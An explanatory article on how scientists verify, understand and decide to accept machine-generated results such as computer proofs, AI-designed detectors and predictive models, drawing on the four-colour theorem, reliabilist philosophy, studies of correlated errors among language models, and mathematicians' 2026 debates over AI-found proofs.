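# How scientists evaluate machine-generated results that go beyond human concepts

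## What it means for a result to go beyond human concepts

Computer systems now produce scientific results that people can test but cannot always explain. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) describes a large batch of new theorems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that the AI company OpenAI released in October 2026. An internal model produced the theorems, and a computer can check many of the proofs. Other programs design laboratory instruments, propose molecules or predict the shapes of proteins. A machine-generated result is a theorem, compound, design or model whose decisive content came from a computer system.

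Every scientific community describes and explains its subject using a conceptual framework, made up of concepts, theories and standard methods. A result has good conceptual fit if the community can state and explain it within that framework. Some machine-generated results fit badly. In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter (2026) uses the title phrase for the risk that AI-generated scientific knowledge becomes incompatible with human understanding. Carter is concerned with the output of these systems, whether or not anyone understands how they work internally. Useful discoveries could go unused in a mass of output that no laboratory or regulator is equipped to interpret.

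### Three kinds of result

What counts as correct depends on the kind of result. A theorem is correct if it follows from accepted axioms by valid steps. A proof fails if any step is invalid, and a single counterexample shows that the claimed theorem is false.

A compound or physical design is correct if, once made, it does what its designers predicted, such as killing a bacterium or picking up a signal. Scientists check this by measuring how well it works, so the answer is a matter of degree and applies to the conditions they tested. A simulation can support a design before anyone builds it, but only as far as the simulated physics is right.

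A predictive model is correct to the extent that its predictions match observations that were not used to build it. AlphaFold, which *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) classes as a specialised scientific system, predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Laboratories can check the prediction by determining the structure with slower methods, such as X-ray crystallography. A model like this can be right about most proteins and badly wrong about another, so any claim that it works must specify a regime, the range of conditions under which it has been tested.

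### Verification, understanding and acceptance

Since the 1950s mathematicians have used computers to search for ways of writing whole numbers as the sum of three cubes, negative numbers allowed. By 2019 only one number up to 100 was still in doubt. Booker and Sutherland (2020), in *On a question of Mordell*, settled it with a search on a grid of 500,000 volunteers' PCs:

(−80538738812075974)³ + 80435758145817515³ + 12602123297335631³ = 42

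Anyone with a program that handles long numbers can confirm this in a moment. Doing so is an example of verification, which means checking that a result is correct by a method the community accepts, whether or not anyone can explain the result.

The number 41 is not a sum of three cubes. Every cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, so a sum of three cubes never leaves 4 or 5, and 41 leaves 5. A reader who follows this argument knows why 41 fails, sees that the argument does not rule out 42 (which leaves 6), and can rule out 40, 49 and 50 without calculating any cubes. Understanding a result means being able to explain why it holds, say when it would fail, and use its ideas elsewhere. The philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion is similar. As Krenn and Champion (2026) report it in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose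 characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation.

When Booker and Sutherland published their solution for 42, no proven theory explained why one existed. The mathematician Roger Heath-Brown had conjectured that every whole number is a sum of three cubes in infinitely many ways unless it leaves a remainder of 4 or 5 when divided by 9, but nobody had proved this. His formula for how often solutions should occur predicts about four for 42 in which all three numbers being cubed are below 10¹⁵ in absolute value, but searches had found none. The equation is certain, but nobody knows why it took numbers that large.

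Acceptance is a community's decision to rely on a result in further work or in practice. It can come long before understanding. Heidari and Mohseni point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete explanation of how it works, and that they still use lithium without one. Trials had shown that the treatments worked, and the need was great.

The limits of verification depend on the method. Replication shows that a finding is robust. A formal check shows that a formal statement follows, provided the statement translates the original question correctly and the checking program is sound. Heidari and Mohseni therefore treat a verified finding as less than an established truth.

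### How a result can outrun people

Some results are too long to read. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that if every positive whole number is coloured red or blue, some triple must be all one colour. They also showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured without producing such a triple, but that this becomes impossible once 7,825 is included.

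The two halves of that theorem require very different evidence. A good colouring of the first 7,824 numbers is a list that a computer can check in a second. Proving the other half means ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings of the first 7,825 numbers. Heule and colleagues turned each number into a true-or-false variable and each triple into two constraints (the three are not all true, and not all false). They split the problem into a million cases and ran a solver on 800 processor cores for about two days. The resulting proof filled almost 200 terabytes. To a human, they wrote, proofs of this type are "a giant heap of random information". Each step is an elementary inference about true and false, but there are far too many steps for a person to follow.

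Ten years later, *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples* (Leng, 2026) gave a shorter proof, which OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra had found. The proof assigns +1 to red numbers and −1 to blue ones. If three such values are not all equal, their three pairwise products add up to −1. A colouring with no single-coloured triple would therefore give −1 for every triple, and an average of −1 over any family of triples. But for a well-chosen family, the average is a sum of squares, which cannot be negative, so no such colouring exists. The hard part is proving that the average is a sum of squares, which Leng does with tools that other mathematicians had already built.

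The short proof gives no bound, so the figure 7,825 still comes from the long computation. *Pythagorean pairs in boxes of prime powers* (2026) notes that the question for three or more colours remains open. Where no one finds a shorter proof, the alternative is a more trustworthy checker. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of the triples result, using a program that had itself been formally proved correct. The check took 2,608 days of processor time, and people still had to judge whether the logical formula matched the original question.

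A compact result can also baffle people if it relies on an unfamiliar idea. The physicist Mario Krenn, working with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, used AI algorithms to design detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space from colliding stars and black holes. Hundreds of researchers had worked on such detectors over two or three decades. The algorithms produced more than a dozen designs that are, at least in theory, more sensitive. Krenn and Champion report that the team could compute the designs by hand and with software, but after half a year of analysis still could not say why they worked.

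When readers lack an idea they need to understand a result, shortening it does not help, but translating it or teaching them the idea can. Krenn's group had found that it usually took weeks to grasp the physics behind a computer-designed experiment. In 2021 it introduced Theseus, a program that represents quantum-optics experiments as graphs and removes whatever is unnecessary, and physicists could usually understand the results at once. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues taught four grandmasters new concepts that they had extracted from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

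Unfamiliar ideas like this may be common. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes research directions that are coherent given existing knowledge but that current researchers are unlikely to reach. It searches for them using one model that scores an idea's coherence and another that scores how likely existing communities are to produce it. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Xeno-Interpretability* that people can express and evaluate such a hypothesis once somebody has formulated it.

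Pierucci and colleagues seek something harder to find, which is content with no adequate human concept behind it. The obvious place to look is a neural network. A network's learning is stored in its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are right, without anyone choosing them to express an idea. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) measured how well successive layers of a grandmaster-level network with 270 million weights encode human chess concepts such as control of the centre. Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive the stronger play.

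*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero, although its training included no human games. Pierucci and colleagues leave open the empirical question of how much of a network lies outside human concepts, but they distinguish locating a pattern inside a network from interpreting it. Researchers may know where a pattern occurs, measure when it is active, and alter it and watch the behaviour change, yet still have no words for what it represents. In that case there may be no concept to teach, but researchers can still experiment on the network and test its predictions in ways that do not depend on interpreting it.

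### Trusting a chess engine

Chess players already rely on machines they cannot always follow. The ICGA, which ran the World Computer Chess Championship, ended the contest in 2024 because humans could no longer beat the top programs and making them stronger had "no real research value". The best programs' Elo ratings, which are based on game results, had risen from about 1600 in 1974 to about 3600. Grandmasters study the engines' lines and, according to Carter, are stronger for it than any earlier generation, even where the moves make no sense to them. Jeannot (2026) writes in *The Industrialization of Research* that people trust an engine's move because the engine wins, not because they understand the move.

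Nobody has proved that the engine's moves are the best ones. Chess has an estimated 10⁴⁵ positions, and the ICGA names solving the game as the next challenge. Players have the engine's record of wins, which is strong evidence because the rules never change and every game ends in an undisputed result.

Science lacks the fixed rules and clear outcomes of chess. Carter notes that a stronger engine cannot change how the pieces move, whereas a stronger scientific intelligence could change the core concepts people use to describe the world, which Thomas Kuhn called a scientific revolution. Success can also be unclear. If a drug lowers blood pressure but not the death rate, doctors have to decide which of the two they were trying to change before they can call the drug a success. Trials are also slow and few, while an engine can play thousands of games from the same starting position. The chess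 comparison is therefore a fair argument for trusting an opaque system where tests are cheap, frequent and undisputed, but a much weaker one for trusting a medicine whose side effects take ten years to show.

### Independent checks, and four views of what they are worth

Where there is no game to win, scientists have several other checks that do not require trusting the system that produced the result. In formal proof checking, a proof assistant (software such as Lean) checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. In experiment and replication, a laboratory makes the compound or device and measures it, and other laboratories repeat the work. A held-out test compares a model's predictions with data that nobody used to build the model. In expert refereeing, specialists judge whether the result and the case for it are sound, and this is the only one of these checks that requires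 someone to follow the argument.

Researchers disagree about whether scientists' wish to know how a result was reached should affect what their community accepts. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly and never explains itself. They write that most people would use its answers, and should. Krenn and Champion imagine a similar oracle for experiments and expect that scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions.

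There are four main positions, and they lead to different decisions about the gravitational-wave detectors. The first holds that passing an independent check is enough, so physicists should adopt a design if a prototype reaches the predicted sensitivity, even if nobody can explain it yet. The second holds that a result counts as a scientific achievement only once people understand it, so a detector that works but that nobody can explain would be a good instrument but incomplete physics. Heidari and Mohseni propose a third position, which is to record separately whether a result passes the check and whether people understand it. Physicists could then use the detector at once, labelled as something no human can yet explain, and funders would pay for the work of explaining it. The fourth position is that results should fit the concepts a field already accepts. A physicist who holds it would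 take the failure to explain the design as a reason to suspect the simulation, and would want that suspicion resolved before construction began.

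## The view that passing an independent check is enough

The strongest case for relying on a result that has passed an independent check, even if nobody can explain it, starts from how scientists already treat one another's work:

1. Scientists can be justified in relying on a result whose evidence they cannot assess, as long as they have good reason to think that a reliable process established it.
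2. A check gives them that reason if it seldom passes wrong results and does not tend to repeat the mistakes of whoever or whatever produced the result.
3. How strongly a passed check supports a result does not depend on whether a person or a machine produced it.
4. Some machine-generated results that nobody can explain pass checks of this kind.

Conclusion: scientists can be justified in relying on those results, within the conditions that the check covered, before anyone can explain them.

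Someone can accept all of this and still value explanations. Few people dispute that some unexplained results pass good checks. People disagree about what entitles scientists to rely on evidence they cannot follow, and about which checks deserve that much weight.

### Relying on evidence that other people hold

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, asked what entitles people to believe that smoking causes lung cancer if they have never seen the studies. He answered that if A has evidence for a claim, and B has good reason to think so, then B has good reason to believe the claim too. B need not understand the evidence, and may lack the training or talent ever to do so. Hardwig believed the theory of relativity, but he had struggled so much with first-year calculus that he doubted he could ever follow the case for the theory.

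Someone who asks a third person whether an expert is any good is then relying on that third person as well. Hardwig concluded that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because a person who insisted on judging every question alone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.

Scientists are often in B's position within their own fields. Hardwig's example was a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors on charmed particles, subatomic particles that decay almost at once. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then searched millions of photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated 47 that involved charm. Many of the paper's authors would not have known how a given number in it was calculated. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the team knows it.

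The reasoning extends less clearly to machines. Hardwig held that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. The chain in the charm experiment did, because somebody had worked out each number. When nobody can say how a neural network produced a result, it isn't obvious who that person would be. Defenders of the view therefore need to explain how test results can themselves be the evidence.

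### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, gave such an account for computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone could inspect. They started from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's illustration was an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine raises the chance that the next cup will be good, whereas a good cup from an unreliable one was luck. In Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four grounds for thinking that it does:

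- verification and validation, which in this narrower engineering sense mean checking that the program solves its equations correctly and comparing its output with measurements
- robustness analysis, which means building models with different structures and seeing whether they agree
- the history of successes and failures of the techniques used in the program
- expert knowledge, which guides the choice of assumptions and the judgement of whether an output is plausible

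Some grounds for trusting a result are stronger than others. Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement weak by itself, although it counts for more in climate science, where data for validation are scarce. Robustness analysis can support one part of a result and not another. They describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing populations linked by travel. The simulations gave closely matching times for the epidemic's peak, but the population model had 5% to 10% more people affected because it used a simpler assumption about who meets whom. The match is a reason to believe the timing but not the exact number of people affected.

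Each ground needs its own support. For instance, a simulation that uses random numbers is only as trustworthy as its random number generator. Durán and Formanek call this a "retrospective reliability chain" and admit they cannot say where it ends.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended the account to machine learning and sorted the grounds into three types. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy and behaviour on unfamiliar data. The second is scientific practice, which covers the expertise and established theory that developers build into an algorithm. The third is social, and covers the debate, testing and replication through which a community accepts or rejects an output. For example, after a system called BenevolentAI picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, other researchers warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune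 systems, and the original team largely accepted the warning.

Durán does not think a high score is enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that overfitting did not explain the original score. Durán still rejects the network's classifications because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to any research on them.

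Durán only partly shares the view that a passed check is enough, because he counts a connection to accepted knowledge as part of what makes an algorithm reliable. But he allows that output from an algorithm without such a connection can still be accepted after later assessment, as a proposed drug is when it succeeds in trials.

A supporter of the simpler view could also reply that the face classifier never passed the relevant check. Its test showed that it could separate two collections of photographs, not that the difference between them was criminality. That seems right, but then someone has to understand the subject well enough to know what a test measures.

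### What makes a check independent

A check is independent to the extent that its errors have different causes from those of the system it checks. Using a separate program, or one from another company, does not guarantee this. Suppose a system produces 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong, and a checker normally misses one wrong result in ten. If the checker's errors are unrelated to the system's, about 10 wrong results get through. If both tend to make the same mistakes, the checker might miss 60 of the 100, even though it did very well when people tested it on other mistakes.

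Formal proof checking does well by this standard. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The proof ran to roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why it is not circular for one computer program to check another. Claude is statistical, while Lean's kernel, the small part that decides whether a proof is valid, applies fixed logical rules. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

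Experiments are independent for a different reason. King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world is not trying to deceive anyone. Whether a molecule kills a bacterium does not depend on a model's training data. Some of this independence is lost if the same system proposes the hypothesis, chooses the experiment and interprets the data, because one mistaken assumption could affect all three steps. King is enthusiastic about machines that do all three, but warns that they could "automate error".

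A second language model is usually a much weaker check. Developers train large models on much of the same public text, so a mistake that is common in the text can end up in all of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also suggests that models may converge because developers use similar architectures and similar training on human feedback. It compared three models' forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations are weak evidence of a shared flaw, because the error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

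Better evidence comes from questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they had different makers and architectures, which suggests that better models will not automatically be better at checking one another. When one model graded others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

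Some of that agreement may only mean that certain wrong options are tempting. Tieman and Markou's study of 38 models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), allowed for this by using the other models' wrong answers to estimate how tempting each option was. It also measured how similar the models' writing was by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. Two texts have patterns in common if they take up much less space when compressed together than separately.

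Shared errors averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning had almost no effect (0.141 against 0.139). The correction also discounts wrong answers that nearly all models give, the errors an extra reviewer is least likely to catch.

A second model can still catch errors it does not share with the first, so it is worth using as a filter. But its approval is much weaker evidence than a successful proof check or experiment, and Tieman and Markou warn that an extra model reviewer may add only "nominal redundancy".

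### A good record under other conditions

The first serious objection is that a system's record of success covers only the conditions in which it succeeded. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the US market. Durán reports that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. Disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove the program wrong, and some of the American claims were exaggerated, but Durán takes the case to show that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. Heidari and Mohseni argue more generally that even an AI more accurate than human researchers might not stay accurate in a new domain.

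Reliabilists accept this risk and limit their claim to particular contexts. Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, argues that researchers need to establish a system's reliability "for a given context". Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that entirely human science also draws conclusions from limited observations and can always be wrong.

The objection also has less force where people can check each result separately. They can accept a proof that Lean's kernel has passed without knowing how often Claude is right about number theory. They rely instead on the kernel's record, which applies across mathematics because the rules of logic are the same in every branch. The objection has more force against predictive models, because people use them for cases they have not checked and so have to rely on the models' past records.

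Even after a result passes an independent check, scientists must still decide whether a new case falls within the conditions tested. A medical model that works in one hospital might depend on the patients' ages, the make of scanner or the doctors' habits. Someone who has only the model's record, and doesn't understand why it works, must guess which of these matters or run new tests, which may take too long if the decision is urgent.

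### An output that nobody can question

Heidari and Mohseni think it is acceptable to depend on a human expert because someone in the community has the understanding, and others can question that person and hold them to account. With an unexplained output, there is nobody to question. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) develops this point into an argument about trust.

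Koskinen distinguishes trusting a colleague, who can betray that trust and has to answer for it, from merely relying on a tool. Scientists already use many instruments they do not understand. Koskinen describes a widely accepted view that this is fine as long as someone else understands the instrument, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust. For a deep neural network there may be no such person, even among its developers. Koskinen gives the example of a printed patch of swirling colours that made image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. Its designers had a theory about why it worked, but the reason is not entirely clear. Koskinen thinks that Durán and Formanek describe current scientific practice well but never say who is responsible when nobody understands the process.

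Ortmann replies with the example of the protein-structure program AlphaFold2. Scientists have to trust the researchers who tested the network, not the network itself, and those researchers can explain what they did and lose their reputations if they did it badly. Hardwig's chain therefore still ends with a person, though that person's evidence is about how often the system is right. Peters adds that developers can take responsibility for a system even if they cannot follow its processing. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, agrees that scientists can be entitled to rely on deep learning, but argues that the principles behind this are new to philosophy, whereas Ortmann sees no new problem.

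Questioning a human expert also achieves less than the objection implies. Hardwig noted that a layperson can challenge an expert but has to let the expert decide whether the challenge is a good one. Koskinen accepts that researchers cannot fully observe their own thinking, so their account of how they reached a conclusion may be incomplete.

Still, when a person argues for a conclusion, fellow experts can ask for the reasons, notice that one of them is bad, and reject the conclusion before anyone runs a test. They cannot do this with an unexplained prediction. AlphaFold2's testers can report how often it was right, and on which kinds of protein, but they cannot tell from this why it predicted a particular structure for a protein nobody has examined. If that prediction is wrong, they may have to find out by experiment.

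The reliabilist answer therefore requires a community to keep enough people who can design and judge tests. Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge. They still disagree with Ortmann because they think science also aims at understanding, which people can lack even when a system is reliable.

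## The view that a result must be understood by people

Someone who says that people must understand a machine-generated result could be making any of three claims:

- Understanding is necessary for truth: nobody can be sure that a result is right until someone understands why it holds.
- Understanding is necessary for acceptance: even if a result is certainly right, a community should not publish it or build on it until someone can explain it.
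- Understanding is necessary for value: a community may accept a result that nobody understands, but such a result does little of what research is for.

A person can accept the claim about value and reject the other two. A number theorist could be certain that a theorem is true, cite it, and still feel that mathematicians have learned almost nothing from it. People often use an argument for one of these claims as if it supported another.

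### The four-colour theorem

In the late 1970s, mathematicians and philosophers argued about a proof that nobody could read in full. It was a proof of the four-colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976, using about 1,200 hours of computer time.

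Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed almost 1,500 configurations, which are small clusters of neighbouring regions. They showed that the smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of these configurations, but also that it could not contain any of them, so no such map exists.

To rule out a configuration, Appel and Haken imagined shrinking it to get a smaller map that four colours are enough for. They then had to turn a four-colouring of the smaller map into one of the original, swapping colours in the ring of regions around the configuration where necessary. The largest ring they needed had 14 regions, which can be coloured in 199,291 essentially different ways. They used a computer for this half of the proof and did the other half by hand.

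The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, named three features that mathematicians expect a proof to have. It should be convincing to competent mathematicians, surveyable (a mathematician can read it through and check it) and formalisable (someone could write it out in a formal logical language). Tymoczko accepted that Appel and Haken's proof was convincing and very probably formalisable, but nobody had surveyed, or could survey, the part done by computer.

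Tymoczko concluded that the four-color theorem had brought experiment into mathematics. To believe the part of the proof done by computer, mathematicians had to believe that the program was right and that the machine had run it correctly, and their evidence for the machine's reliability came from engineering and physics. Running the program was therefore a kind of experiment, and anyone who called the result a theorem was changing what "proof" meant. Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician so brilliant that his colleagues began to accept "Simon says" as a justification. People have better evidence for trusting computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon, but it is still the kind of evidence a scientist has for trusting an instrument.

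Tymoczko was asking what kind of evidence mathematicians had for the theorem, and he did not doubt that it was true. His argument doesn't show that a result must be understood to be true. Surveying a proof also doesn't require understanding it, since a careful reader can confirm every line without seeing why the theorem holds.

Paul Teller (1980) replied in *Computer Proof* that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. On that view, Appel and Haken had changed the method of checking but not the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker (1980), in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof*, agreed with Tymoczko that the proof depended on experience but denied that this was new. Anyone who does a long calculation on paper relies on their own accuracy, which they know only from experience.

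The history of the four color theorem supports these replies. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof short enough for any mathematician to read, and it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, checking part of Appel and Haken's proof for a thesis, found an error in the half they had done by hand. Appel and Haken later repaired it.

According to Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, confidence in the theorem grew gradually until a simpler computer proof made acceptance almost universal. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published such a proof in 1997, using 633 configurations and new programs, after they had tried to read the original and given up. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in the proof assistant Coq, whose kernel checked the reasoning and the calculations together. Tymoczko could have called that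 one more experiment, but by then mathematicians had repeated the experiment in several independent ways and always got the same result.

Mathematicians therefore accepted the four-color theorem although nobody had read the whole proof, which counts against the claim that a proof must be surveyable to be accepted. The case is weaker evidence that they would accept a proof nobody understands, because Appel and Haken had designed the computer's task and could explain why their strategy worked. They lacked only an explanation of why so many separate cases all worked out.

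### Thurston on what progress is

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician and Fields medalist William Thurston attributed the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem mainly to "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof", rather than to doubts about the proof. As Collas (2026) recalls in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems, and he measured their success by whether other people could think more clearly as a result.

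His example of understanding was the derivative. A person can think of it as the slope of a tangent, as a speed, as the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point, or as what the curve looks like under stronger and stronger microscopes. The formal definition is the same for all of these, but each way of thinking leads to different questions, and someone who knows only the definition will miss most of them.

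Thurston also described what happened when he proved theorems without passing on his understanding. As a young man he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, and mathematicians were advising students to stay out because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He blamed his papers, which were hard for outsiders to follow, and his assumption that colleagues mainly wanted answers; he did not believe the subject was exhausted. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time teaching people his way of thinking and circulating notes. That field grew, and others proved theorems in it that he had not.

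This is one man's account of two fields, which may have differed in other ways, but it still supports the claim about value. Everyone accepted the theorems on foliations, and Thurston himself understood them, but the field suffered because so few other people understood them.

Thurston also wrote that mathematics is reliable mainly because mathematicians think critically about ideas, and much less because they check formal arguments. That was a fair description in 1994, when hardly anyone wrote formal proofs. It doesn't apply well to a theorem that Lean's kernel has checked line by line, because the theorem's reliability doesn't depend on anyone having thought about the ideas.

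### De Regt's criterion in the sciences

Henk de Regt has given the most developed account of this kind for the empirical sciences, with Dennis Dieks in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005) and at length in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). On his account, a theory is intelligible to the scientists who use it if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. To understand a phenomenon, they must be able to explain it with an intelligible, consistent theory that fits the observations.

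The standard example is the theory that a gas consists of fast-moving molecules. Heating a gas in a sealed container makes its molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. A physicist can see this at once, and can also see that squeezing the container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will have less far to travel between collisions with the walls. The physicist needs a calculation only to work out how far the pressure rises.

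De Regt cares about this ability for a practical reason: a theory doesn't come with instructions for applying it. A scientist has to decide what to leave out, such as whether to treat the molecules as tiny hard balls, and can only do that well with some feel for what difference it will make. The physicists who studied the AI-designed gravitational-wave detectors lacked that feel. They could calculate what would happen if someone moved a mirror, but might not have been able to guess the result without calculating.

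The criterion does not support the claim about truth, because the same theory can be intelligible to one group and baffling to another, depending on their skills. In 1926 physicists had two versions of quantum mechanics, Heisenberg's matrices and Schrödinger's waves. Many found the waves far easier to work with, but the two versions turned out to be mathematically equivalent, so neither could be truer than the other. The criterion does support the claim about value, because understanding helps scientists extend a theory to new cases. It supports the claim about acceptance only where people need to extend a theory in this way. A hospital that uses a drug exactly as the trials did has much less need to do so.

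### Thurston's argument in 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI systems were solving major open problems, and many mathematicians responded much as Thurston had. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands, appeared on 2 June with 23 recommendations. Michael Harris of Columbia University, explaining why he had helped to write it, said that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding (Harris (2026), *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*). *End of Civilization News* (2026) quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze's endorsement of the declaration, which uses almost the same words.

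On 11 September Tao (2026) posted *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement by 25 Fields medallists, including himself. The medallists argued that famous problems had served as landmarks, because solving one was a sure sign that somebody had new ideas. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying those ideas until they were fit for a textbook. An AI company that treats the problems as a benchmark can get the answers without the new ideas or the years of work on them. They warned that mass-producing "true/false" statements "could destroy fertile ground". Within a week the statement had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

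Terence Tao makes the fullest argument for this position in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). He lists several goals of mathematical research, including solving problems, developing theories, training students and understanding the world. In the past, progress on one usually brought progress on the others, so mathematicians could judge their work by the problems they solved. Tao expects AI to break that link. He cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

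In his lecture "Math 2.0" at Caltech on 9 October, Tao said that further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone was harmful to the long-term health of mathematics. The Indian Express reports that he compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but are not the destination. He thought failed attempts and partial progress could be worth more than the final solution.

Few people in this debate reject the claim about value. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told a Stanford symposium that people might soon outsource thinking but could never outsource understanding (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers*, 2026). People disagree more about the accompanying prediction that fields will decline if machines solve their best problems. Thurston's experience with foliations is a reason to worry, and the mathematician Vamsi Pritham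 Pingali told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had already solved "entire research programmes" that young researchers were working on. But AI systems have been solving such problems for only a few months, too short a time to see whether people leave a field or find new questions in it.

### Tao's test for publication

Tao also proposes that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. At Stanford he added that the speaker should be able to take questions. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as "incomplete", even after formal verification.

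Tao's reasons for the word "incomplete" concern what happens after a proof is verified, not whether the theorem is true. Other mathematicians have to digest a proof before they can use its ideas, and volunteer referees have little time. He also thinks that a well-written text is not enough. A human author's proof usually shows where the author struggled, perhaps through an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. Tao learned the methods of the analyst Jean Bourgain by struggling through papers that frustrated him. An AI system can remove the signs of difficulty and leave a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from".

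When Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, he published the Lean files but no version for people to read. A machine-written draft had run to more than 250,000 pages. He said he meant to understand the argument and write it up properly, but he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*). Independent checkers confirmed the proof within a day, but by Tao's test it was not ready for publication.

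Mathematicians objected to the proof for different reasons. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes several of their complaints to newspapers and magazines. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. He was objecting to Alpöge's conduct, which fits the claim about acceptance. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about asking why, and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". His complaint is about the proof's value, as is James Maynard's more hopeful comment that it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it. None of these remarks implies that the hypothesis might be false.

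Mathematicians' interest in another proof also suggests that they care about more than truth. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that they are still working through a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. They could have stopped reading if they had only wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true.

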